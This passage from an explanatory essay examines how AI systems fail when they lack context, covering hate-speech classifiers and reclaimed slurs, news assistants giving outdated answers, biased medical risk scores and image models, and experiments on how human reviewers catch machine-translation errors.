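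Two of the researchers read 928 wrongly flagged sentences to find out what had gone wrong. They were unsure about 9% to 17% of them, depending on the service, sometimes because they needed more context. They judged that another 2% to 13% were hateful after all. Some of the measured errors are therefore labeling errors, and in others a person who saw only the sentence could not have done much better.

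Dialect can also act as a cue. In earlier work summarised by Hartmann and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated more strongly with hate speech labels than features of what the researchers called White-aligned English did. A model trained on such labels can penalise people for how they speak. The people who labelled the training texts may be partly at fault, since Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that human moderators' stereotyping passes into the software.

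Several of these services have changed since the audits. Perspective, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, is being phased out, and platforms are adopting language models that apply a written policy to each post.

### Slurs used by the people they target

In principle, a model could be given a written policy that allows a slur when members of the group use it about themselves. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this with 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs against Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Chance and Chang compared the majority label, "reclaimed" or "derogatory", with the output of four general models, four moderation systems and Perspective.

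Agreement was poor. The researchers measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs, and almost every system scored below zero for the slur against Black people. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

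The test was somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators had been told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt did not make this explicit. The labels therefore relied on information that a moderation system usually lacks. Some moderation systems were also designed for a different purpose. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, was built mainly to check requests to chatbots, and the researchers had to convert its outputs into "reclaimed" and "derogatory". GPT-4o and the other models were also old by 2026.

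Definitions moved GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two of the moderation systems closer to the community's judgement, but moved Llama 3 and WildChat further away. The explanations changed more consistently than the decisions. Models began to write about "camaraderie" and "pride", words taken from the definitions, and stopped mentioning details of the posts such as emojis.

ShieldGemma, a moderation system from Google, improved the most when the researchers added a line saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. The average probability of a violation it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform drop that did not help the system tell the two apart. That description seems a little harsh, since the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, but they are right that the change also lets more real abuse through.

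A definition of reclaiming a slur doesn't give the model any information about who wrote a particular post, but the rest of the post sometimes does. In one of five cases that the Oversight Board (2026) published on 16 June, Meta had removed a Greek podcast clip in which a guest used a slur for gay men. According to Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), the guest was a transgender drag queen describing themselves, and the host was also a drag queen. Meta reversed all five removals after the Board raised them.

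Human reviewers also make this error. In April 2026 the Board ruled on a set of images from Brazil that Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) describes as a tribute to the love stories of older women. Two of the images contained a reclaimed slur. The Advocate reports that Meta's reviewers focused on a single image, which did not contain the slur, instead of considering the whole post. They worked like a translation system that receives one sentence at a time. A better model would not have helped if the platform had shown it only that image.

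Fixed lists of slurs cause a related problem. Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) concerns a comment containing "tugeges", which Meta translates as "retarded Kikuyu" and treats as a slur. Meta removed the comment, but the Oversight Board overturned the decision in December 2025. Lists also miss hate expressed through harmless-looking symbols. In February 2026, the Board overturned decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys (Oversight Board, 2026). It also asked Meta to audit the training data for its automated systems, according to the Board's *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*.

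The Board has criticised Meta for "repeated errors" with slurs that people use about themselves. The Board chooses its cases from appeals, so they can't show how often these errors happen.

### News answers that were true last month

An AI assistant answers a question about the news by matching it with articles and with patterns from its training, then writing a likely answer. It must account for when each article appeared and what kind of article it is. For example, "Francis" was the right answer to a question about the current Pope until April 2025.

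*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a large audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, examined AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Radiodays Europe, the study used 30 core questions. The journalists rated each answer's accuracy, sources and context, and whether it kept opinion separate from fact.

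The EBU (2025) reports at least one significant fault in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. The most common problem was missing, misleading or wrong attribution, found in 31% of answers, while 20% had major faults of accuracy. These two shares add up to 51%, which exceeds the 45% with any significant fault, so at least 6% of all answers had both problems. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports significant faults in 76% of Gemini's answers, largely because of problems with sources. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

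The 45% includes responses with wrong or missing sources. These are serious faults in journalism, but they don't mean that the assistant misread a situation, so the 45% is not a rate of contextual errors. The table sorts some of the faults described in press accounts. The Pope example comes from The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, and the finding about opinion and satire comes from ASIS International. The other examples come from Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*.

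| Fault | Context that would have prevented it | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT named Francis as Pope months after his death | The date of the question | Contextual |
| Copilot gave Portuguese election results that ignored the vote of May 2025 | The date of the question | Contextual |
| Assistants presented opinion or satire as fact | The kind of article | Contextual |
| Assistants made up links and quotations | None | Fabrication |
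| Perplexity claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing on a story it had covered | None, since the articles were available | Failed search or plain error |

The broadcasters have an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for readers, and the journalists were judging answers about their own field. The journalists were also best able to tell that an answer was out of date or that a column was meant as a joke. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study but say the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

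Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a Polish readership research organisation presented a repeat of the study in January 2026, with results similar to those from other countries and languages. There seems to have been no new international round by July, since Advanced Television's account of an EBU event that month, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gives the 2025 figures. The 45% figure describes the assistants of mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced their models.

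*More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, The Decoder's summary of a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, reports that 10% of people now get news from chatbots each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 4% of respondents always or often click through to the original source.

### Compared with translation

All of these systems infer what is likely in a given case from what is typical. A moderation system that can't distinguish a friend from an enemy has the same limit as a translation system that has to guess a speaker's gender. The systems' outputs differ in what a person needs in order to check them and in who is likely to notice an error.

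| Output | What a check requires | Who is likely to notice an error |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The source text and knowledge of both languages | A bilingual reader |
| Transcript or clinical note | The recording | The speaker, if someone shows them the text |
| Moderation decision | The whole post, its thread and some knowledge of the writer | The writer, if the post disappears; the people it attacks, if it stays up |
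| News answer | The original article and its date | A reader who already knows the news |

A moderation error differs from the others because it is an action rather than a text. Readers who never see a removed post cannot examine it, as they could a bad translation. The writer, however, usually knows at once that something has gone wrong and may be able to appeal.

The missing fact is also easier to supply in some cases than in others. A news assistant can look up today's date and the date of an article, so stale answers are mostly a failure to use available context. Transcription software can detect and skip parts of a recording where nobody is speaking. For reclaimed slurs, the useful fact is often the writer's ethnicity or sexuality. A platform could ask for it, but would then hold a list of its gay users, which in some countries could harm them far more than having a post removed.

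## Audits of risk scores and medical image readers

A risk score or a yes/no diagnosis has no wording that might strike a reader as odd. A score of 87 looks the same whether it reflects how ill a patient is or a proxy that usually accompanies illness. Auditors therefore have to compare the output with other facts about the same patients, and choosing those facts is often the hard part. The proxy in these systems is either the recorded label that developers train on or a surface cue in the data.

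### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. This care is expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need it most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used of these programs in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Unlike most auditors, they had the software's inputs and scores, knew what it was meant to predict, and could look up what happened to the patients afterwards.

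The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software scored each patient using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra care, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

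The researchers found the fault by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

The developers had trained the software to predict the cost of a patient's care, and it did this about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost tends to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient. All the patients had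 insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the difference in cost, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

The paper's best-known result is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients above the automatic cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this figure from a simulation, not a corrected model. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. They never brought in sick White patients from below the cut-off, so 46.5% is probably higher than the share that selection by illness alone would produce.

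In a separate experiment, the researchers measured the effect of changing the label by training three new models on the same kind of data and varying only what each predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Black patients in this group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
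| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, so a buyer who compared the two versions on how well they predicted cost would have preferred the original, more biased one.

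The manufacturer repeated the audit on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors had done little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. According to the paper, doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

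A better label worked here because the hospital had already recorded one for the same patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a way to choose between such labels early and reports a test on 1,024 patients from a set of insurance claims, about 3% of the data. The method can compare only labels that somebody has collected. The new label, a count of chronic conditions, is a much closer measure of need than cost is, but it could still miss some of the people who have been getting too little care, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses to count.

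### Why asthma seemed to protect people

In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

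According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

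In the invented figures below, asthma patients are more likely to die than other patients who get the same treatment. They appear to be at lower risk overall because they are much more likely to get intensive care.

| | Deaths per 1,000 without intensive care | Deaths per 1,000 with intensive care | Share sent to intensive care | Deaths per 1,000 in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 200 | 50 | 90% | 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 50 = 65 |
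| No asthma | 120 | 30 | 10% | 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 30 = 111 |

A model that learns only from the patients' histories and recorded deaths will treat asthma as lowering the risk of death by about 40%. If a hospital used the model to keep asthma patients out of intensive care, 200 in 1,000 of them would die instead of 65.

The usual test of accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the patients in the test data had received the same treatment as those in the training data. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model scores better on the test by learning such patterns, and says that the same model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients who get the usual care, which the recorded deaths show, whereas a doctor deciding whether to send someone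 home needs to know what would happen without that care.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to fix it, but they could not see what other such patterns the networks had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see that weight and change it.

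Caruana and colleagues later returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model that is both readable and more flexible:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ sets the average risk, and each f is the contribution of one feature or one pair of features. Doctors can view each contribution as a graph and redraw it or set it to zero. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843. It again treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, and it did the same with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that had gone unnoticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these two conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

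A readable model helps only if a reader finds the pattern strange. Doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, but they might not have questioned a false pattern that matched their expectations.

More data of the same kind would not have helped. In the invented example, a million extra records would only make the estimates of 65 and 111 deaths per 1,000 more precise. Researchers would need to know who received which treatment and have enough comparable asthma patients who did not get intensive care. Doctors cannot ethically withhold treatment to create that group, and the patients who went without it may have been the mildest cases. A correction by hand may therefore be the best option available, even though it rests on medical judgement rather than data.

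### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that makes the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A program that learns to look for drains can therefore identify many cases of pneumothorax, but doctors will have already found and treated them.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found signs that a model was detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) partly from the chest drains used to treat it. The model was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set and found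 that 80% had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall figure therefore mostly reflected its performance on patients who had already been treated and were no longer in much danger.

The researchers also tried to find the problem automatically, using software to group the pneumothorax images according to the model's internal representation of them. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with more errors and 84% of those in the group with fewer. A doctor comparing the two groups would probably have spotted the difference. But the same method did not separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone X-rays.

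The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 does not prove that the model used the drain, because cases with a drain might also have had larger collapses that were easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. It found that models were more confident of a pneumothorax when an image contained a drain, whether or not the patient had the condition.

Adding data can fix this fault if the new data break the link between the drain and the diagnosis. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) used training sets in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other images did not. Its test sets had equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and diagnosis. This balanced test would expose a program that looked only for drains, because its accuracy would fall from 75% on images like those in training to 50% on the test set.

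Building such a set requires someone to know about the cue and label it. One of the two collections had no drain labels, so the researchers trained a second program to find drains and discarded the images for which its results were uncertain. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that audits that compare recorded categories, such as age or sex, cannot detect a fault tied to something unrecorded, such as a subtle difference in how a hospital takes its images.

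### Do current models look at the image?

Multimodal models take both an image and a written question, so the wording can also provide surface cues. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested this by removing the images from multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-5's score fell from 81% to 68% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and from 87% to 83% on questions from *JAMA*. Some of these questions describe the patient's illness in detail, so a good doctor could also answer them without the image.

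The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 67% and 37%. Guessing would give 20%. GPT-4o got only 3% without the image because it usually, and correctly, refused to answer.

The models seem to have used the familiar sets of answer options as a cue. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to 20%. Many of the questions are available online, so the models may have learned from them during training.

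In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83% to 52%, which they see as evidence that the models rely on learned pairings between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept giving the old answer and got nearly every question wrong. GPT-5 chose the answer that matched the new image about half the time, and some of the new images may have been harder to interpret.

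*MIRAGE* (2026) makes a broader case against such scores. For every combination of model and test in the study, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because accuracy without images includes lucky guesses. On the 175 questions used by Gu and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 scored 38% without images and gained 29 points with them, but guessing accounts for 20 of the 38 points.

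*MIRAGE* also reports that a small model trained only on the text of questions and answers beat every leading multimodal system, and human radiologists, on a chest X-ray test. This result seriously undermines the test, since many of the answers can evidently be worked out from the wording alone, but it does not show that the other systems got their scores in the same way. Leading models also confidently described details such as number plates and expiry dates in images they had not been given, which is more direct evidence of a problem.

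Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, avoided the problem of revealing answer options by asking yes/no questions about single findings. They tested five small open models on 6,048 questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. They then swapped each X-ray for another patient's with the opposite answer, and separately made harmless changes such as a slight rotation. Their measure is

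P(answer changes after the swap) − P(answer changes after a harmless change),

which is 1 for a model that always follows the image correctly and 0 for one that ignores it. The table leaves out the fifth model, which answered "no" to almost everything. In the second collection of X-rays, radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

| Model | Accuracy over all findings | Reliance on the image | Pneumothorax cases found, ChestX-ray14 | Pneumothorax cases found, second collection |
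|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 70% | 0.42 | 38% | 47% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62% | 0.46 | 67% | 86% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53% | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 0.08 | 0% | 0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 cases in each collection. Their explanations were fluent and specific, and often stated that the lungs were fully expanded. In a sample of 150 pneumothorax images, Qwen2.5-VL reported a drain in 53% but a pneumothorax in none, so it did not use the drain as a cue.

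The paper's title slightly overstates the case against average accuracy, since the two models that missed every case scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Average accuracy can be more misleading with an ordinary mix of patients. If 5% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, a model that always answers "no" will miss every case and still be right 95% of the time.

Extra medical training helped one model but not another. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra medical training, yet Lingshu detected two thirds of the cases in ChestX-ray14 and HuatuoGPT-Vision detected none. Using a larger model did not reliably help either. A version of Qwen2.5-VL about ten times larger detected only 4%, while a larger MedGemma detected 57%.

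Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on the internal signals of the two failing models. It could detect pneumothorax even though the models never reported it, so some of the missing information was already in the models. Training that changes how a model uses such information in its answers may therefore be more useful than extra X-rays.

These are small models, and the largest commercial systems may do much better. A hospital can run the same swap test on any system it is considering if it has X-rays with reliable labels and counts the missed cases separately for each diagnosis.

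## Experiments on review: who catches the errors?

Organisations that use error-prone software often have a person check its output. Suppose an office translates 1,000 documents by machine, 50 of the translations contain a critical error, and a reviewer catches and corrects 80% of these. Review cuts the rate of critical errors from 5% to 1%, but ten people still receive a wrong translation that the reviewer has approved.

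The 80% is invented. An office can't work out the real figure from its own corrections, because it would also need to know how many errors the reviewer missed.

### Professional translators

In late 2025, the Open Knowledge Association (OKA) compared AI drafts of 119 Wikipedia articles with the versions its paid translators published. The translators changed 27% of the AI text, and 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning. About a quarter of the corrections fixed weaknesses already present in the original article. Zimmerman, OKA's founder, describes the method in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog.

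The 27% measures editing rather than error, and some of the edits may be rewording that another translator would have left alone. OKA's translators also check facts and citations. The work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article, which is longer than any hospital could spend on a discharge note.

None of these figures measures how many errors the translators missed, but some certainly got through. Wikipedia editors restricted several of OKA's translators over invented citations. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* gives the example of a citation in a draft about the French La Bourdonnaye family. Zimmerman also mentions broken formatting and translators who clearly hadn't read their own output, although OKA requires them to review every sentence. In the case he considers most serious, a translator added material that was not in the source,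 with a citation to an unrelated page. He calls this a bad editorial decision rather than a mistranslation, but says the AI draft made it easier to overlook.

He also says that editors flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles for such problems. That figure counts complaints rather than errors, and a reader who doesn't know the source language can notice a broken citation but is unlikely to notice that a smooth sentence means something different from the original.

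When two people check the same text separately, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the errors, there were 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so about 4 are left. This assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice both reviewers will tend to miss the same smooth, plausible ones, so the true number left is probably higher. OKA is considering peer review before publication, which could supply the data for such an estimate if the second translator worked without seeing the first one's corrections.

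OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas, so that translators have no reason to rush. Even so, unusually high output was sometimes an early sign that a translator's work needed closer review. This fits the idea that people who work fast check less, but it is one organisation's observation, not an experiment on time pressure.

Correcting a draft also differs from translating from scratch, because the draft already suggests an answer. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, mention a long-standing concern that post-edited text sounds unnatural. If editors keep awkward phrasing because it was in the draft, they may keep wrong meanings too. A smooth draft gives them even less reason to stop. The medical translator Carol Bereuter described this problem when she said that AI errors had become harder to spot. Her remark is testimony, but researchers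 could test it by putting the same error into a smooth sentence and a clumsy one, giving each version to different translators, and varying the time allowed.

### Doctors who read both languages

A translator may see that a sentence is wrong without knowing how much the error matters to a patient. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked three physicians who read English and Chinese to judge both the accuracy of translations and how much any errors mattered to patients. The physicians reviewed 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. The researchers chose sentences with complex wording or words with several meanings, so the error rate is higher than in ordinary notes.

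The physicians judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate but rated only 9 as a moderate or greater risk, so they considered at least four inadequate translations less than a moderate risk. A hospital with little time for corrections would want to know which inadequate translations were the most dangerous. But the three physicians disagreed about some risk ratings and had to meet to settle them, and few wards have a doctor who reads Chinese.

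Experts don't always overrule a machine when they should, either. The doctors who could have corrected the cost-based risk scores for Black patients changed little. Earlier experiments cited by Mehandru and colleagues found that people tend to rely too much on automated systems, a tendency called automation bias, and that explanations meant to prevent this can increase their trust in wrong predictions. Automation bias is one reason to tell experts where to look. The Heidelberg model is meant to do this by marking doubtful passages in radiology reports.

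### Doctors who read only English

In the main part of the study, Mehandru and colleagues recruited 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. For each sentence, the physicians decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Doctors already make similar decisions, as about 31% of the participants said they used Google Translate at least monthly when writing discharge instructions.

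Everyone first judged all 28 sentences without help. The researchers then randomly assigned 35 physicians to see a back-translation by Google Translate and 30 to see a label based on a quality estimation program from the COMET family. The label said that the translation was consistent with the source, kept most of its meaning, or kept only some and missed significant parts.

The researchers scored each physician with

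(1/S) × Σ (± c/5),

where S is the number of sentences and c is the physician's confidence. The sign is plus for a correct decision and minus for a wrong one, so a confident error costs more than a hesitant one. The published averages seem to be percentages. On that scale, someone who was always fully confident and right 60% of the time would score 20.

The group with labels improved from 11.2 to 19.6. The group with back-translations went from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be due to chance. Seeing the sentences a second time can't explain the labels group's gain, because the other group also saw them twice.

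However, the physicians with back-translations did far better on the translations that could do harm. The table shows the share of physicians in each group who made the right decision on seven of the sentences.

| English sentence (some shortened) | Risk of the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy: resume two drugs, plus "1 week of clonazepam bridge" | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
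| Start doxycycline and Keflex, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| A vasovagal response caused the fainting | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Norco for pain, but no drinking or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The labels explain part of the difference. The program gave both high-risk translations the middle label, so doctors read that the translation kept most of the meaning, and 63% of them would have given the patient the sentence about the knee. The epilepsy sentence got the lowest label, but a fifth of the doctors who saw it would still have given the patient the translation. Participants were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the discharge instructions with the patient, which may have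 made them more willing to take the risk.

Back-translation made the doctors more suspicious in general. They were better than the other group at rejecting bad translations but worse at accepting good ones, probably because translating back into English adds errors. Most of them still accepted a bad translation of the sentence about ibuprofen, so they were not simply rejecting everything. Rejecting too many translations is the safer mistake for a drug dose, but for a whole page of instructions it might leave the patient with nothing in Chinese.

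An earlier experiment summarised by Mehandru and colleagues had a different result. People booking a hotel room in a language they didn't speak became much more confident when they saw back-translations, but their messages were translated no better. The doctors may have done better because the researchers had chosen sentences likely to go wrong, so the back-translations often looked odd. The study of doctors also tested one language pair and used tools that are now out of date, Google Translate and a 2021 scoring program.

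### Why back-translation can hide an error

Suppose a doctor writes "hold the medicine", meaning that the patient should pause it, and software translates this as *mantenga el medicamento*, which tells the patient to keep taking it. *Mantener* can mean "keep", "maintain" or "hold", so the software may translate the Spanish back into "hold the medicine". The doctor sees her own words, reads them as she meant them and concludes that the translation is right.

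| Spanish | What the patient understands | Possible back-translation | What the doctor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mantenga el medicamento* | Keep taking it | "Hold the medicine" | Correct, although it is wrong |
| *Mantenga el medicamento* | Keep taking it | "Keep the medicine" | Wrong |
| *Suspenda el medicamento* | Stop taking it | "Suspend the medicine" | Perhaps wrong, although it is correct |

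A round trip tests whether the English could be a translation of the Spanish. If an English word has two senses, and the Spanish word for the wrong sense also translates back to it, the error goes undetected. A correct translation may come back in different words and look worse. In the 2019 study of discharge instructions, bilingual people translated the Spanish back as "keep the medication". They could choose English words that made the Spanish meaning plain, whereas software may reuse the ambiguous one.

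Developers also use round-trip translation to compare models. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three smaller language models then rated how much of the original meaning each result kept. The method needs no reference translations or judges who know languages such as Kinyarwanda or Fijian.

The researchers left out several kinds of sentence that round-trip translation can't test. It can't show whether a deliberate ambiguity survived, because translating normally means choosing one sense. Puns that depend on English sounds disappear in any other language. The scores also don't measure style or formality. A French version that addresses a patient too familiarly would not score lower, since "tu" and "vous" both return as "you".

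Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in translating out of English and back can cancel each other. This may affect one of their more encouraging findings, that a leading model handled idioms almost perfectly. If a model translates "raining cats and dogs" word for word into a language without that idiom, readers won't understand it, but translating it back can restore the English phrase and get a full score. Three professional linguists agreed fairly well with the judges on 300 examples, with a correlation of 0.78. But the linguists also compared English with English, so their agreement doesn't show that the translation in between was good.

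A bad back-translation is also hard to interpret. When a sentence comes back from Kinyarwanda garbled, the user can't tell whether the patient would receive a bad translation or the software made the error only when translating it back.

Round trips do expose some important losses. The hardest passages that Burkert and colleagues found mentioned two people of the same gender and left the reader to infer who did what. Models often kept the events and dropped the actors. In their simplified example, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". Someone who checked an asylum statement this way could notice that the attacker was missing from a sentence. Burkert and colleagues also cite research in which round-trip quality rose with the quality of the translation itself. That supports using round trips to compare systems, but a match on a single sentence is still weak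 evidence that its translation is safe.

### Asking questions about the translation

A doctor who compares two English texts has to decide whether each small difference matters. *AskQE* (2025) describes software that does part of this work for people who can't read the translation, such as an English speaker who needs to know whether a French version of a COVID-19 protocol is fit to share. The software writes questions about the important facts in the source, then answers them twice, once from the source and once from the back-translated output. If the answers differ, it warns the user.

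For the kidney instruction, the question might be "Should the patient take the medicine before speaking to the doctor?" The answer from the source text is "no". If the Spanish translates back as "keep the medicine", the answer from the back-translation is "yes", and the doctor can see what is wrong. If a correct translation comes back as "suspend the medicine", both answers are "no", and she can ignore the change of wording. Either result is more useful to her than a numerical score or a back-translation alone.

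But if *mantenga* is translated back as "hold", both answers are "no" and the error stays hidden, because both are based on the same misleading English. A possible remedy is to have a model answer from the Spanish text and translate only its "yes" or "no", so that the ambiguous English word never reappears. This would need a model that works well in the target language, so it would help least in the languages where users most need a check.

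*AskQE* reports that the method separates critical errors from minor ones, which is what a hospital needs, and that its results agree well with established quality estimation scores. That agreement is weaker evidence for the method, since those scores miss many contextual errors. The method also can't find an error unless one of its questions covers the fact that changed. For example, questions about the dose and the follow-up date won't reveal a mistranslated instruction about whether to take the drug.

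### Good and useless warnings

According to Realtid, CNRS researcher François Yvon expects the real breakthrough to come when systems can flag uncertain output. How much these warnings help depends on which passages are flagged and how the reviewer handles the rest.

In the office with 1,000 documents, suppose that software flags 200 of them. The reviewer reads these carefully and catches 95% of their critical errors. To make up the time, she skims the other 800 and catches 60%. Let d be the share of the 50 dangerous documents that the software flags. The number of errors left is

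50 × (1 − 0.95d − 0.6 × (1 − d)) = 20 − 17.5d.

A good signal might flag 40 of the 50, while a useless one that picks documents at random would flag about 10.

| Signal | Dangerous documents flagged | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 10 |
| Good | 40 of 50 | 44 | 6 |
| Useless | 10 of 50 | 33.5 | 16.5 |

The useless signal is worse than no signal because it draws the reviewer's attention away from most of the dangerous documents. Under these assumptions, a signal has to flag at least 57% of the dangerous documents to help. A reviewer could avoid the harm by ignoring a useless signal, but only if she knew it was useless.

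The labels in the study by Mehandru and colleagues show how hard it is to choose a threshold for warnings. The lowest label marked 4 of the 28 sentences, including 2 of the 9 that posed a moderate or greater risk. Treating the middle label as a warning too would have caught 7 of the 9, but would have flagged half of the sentences. If half of the text carries a warning, the reviewer saves little time and may stop taking the warnings seriously.

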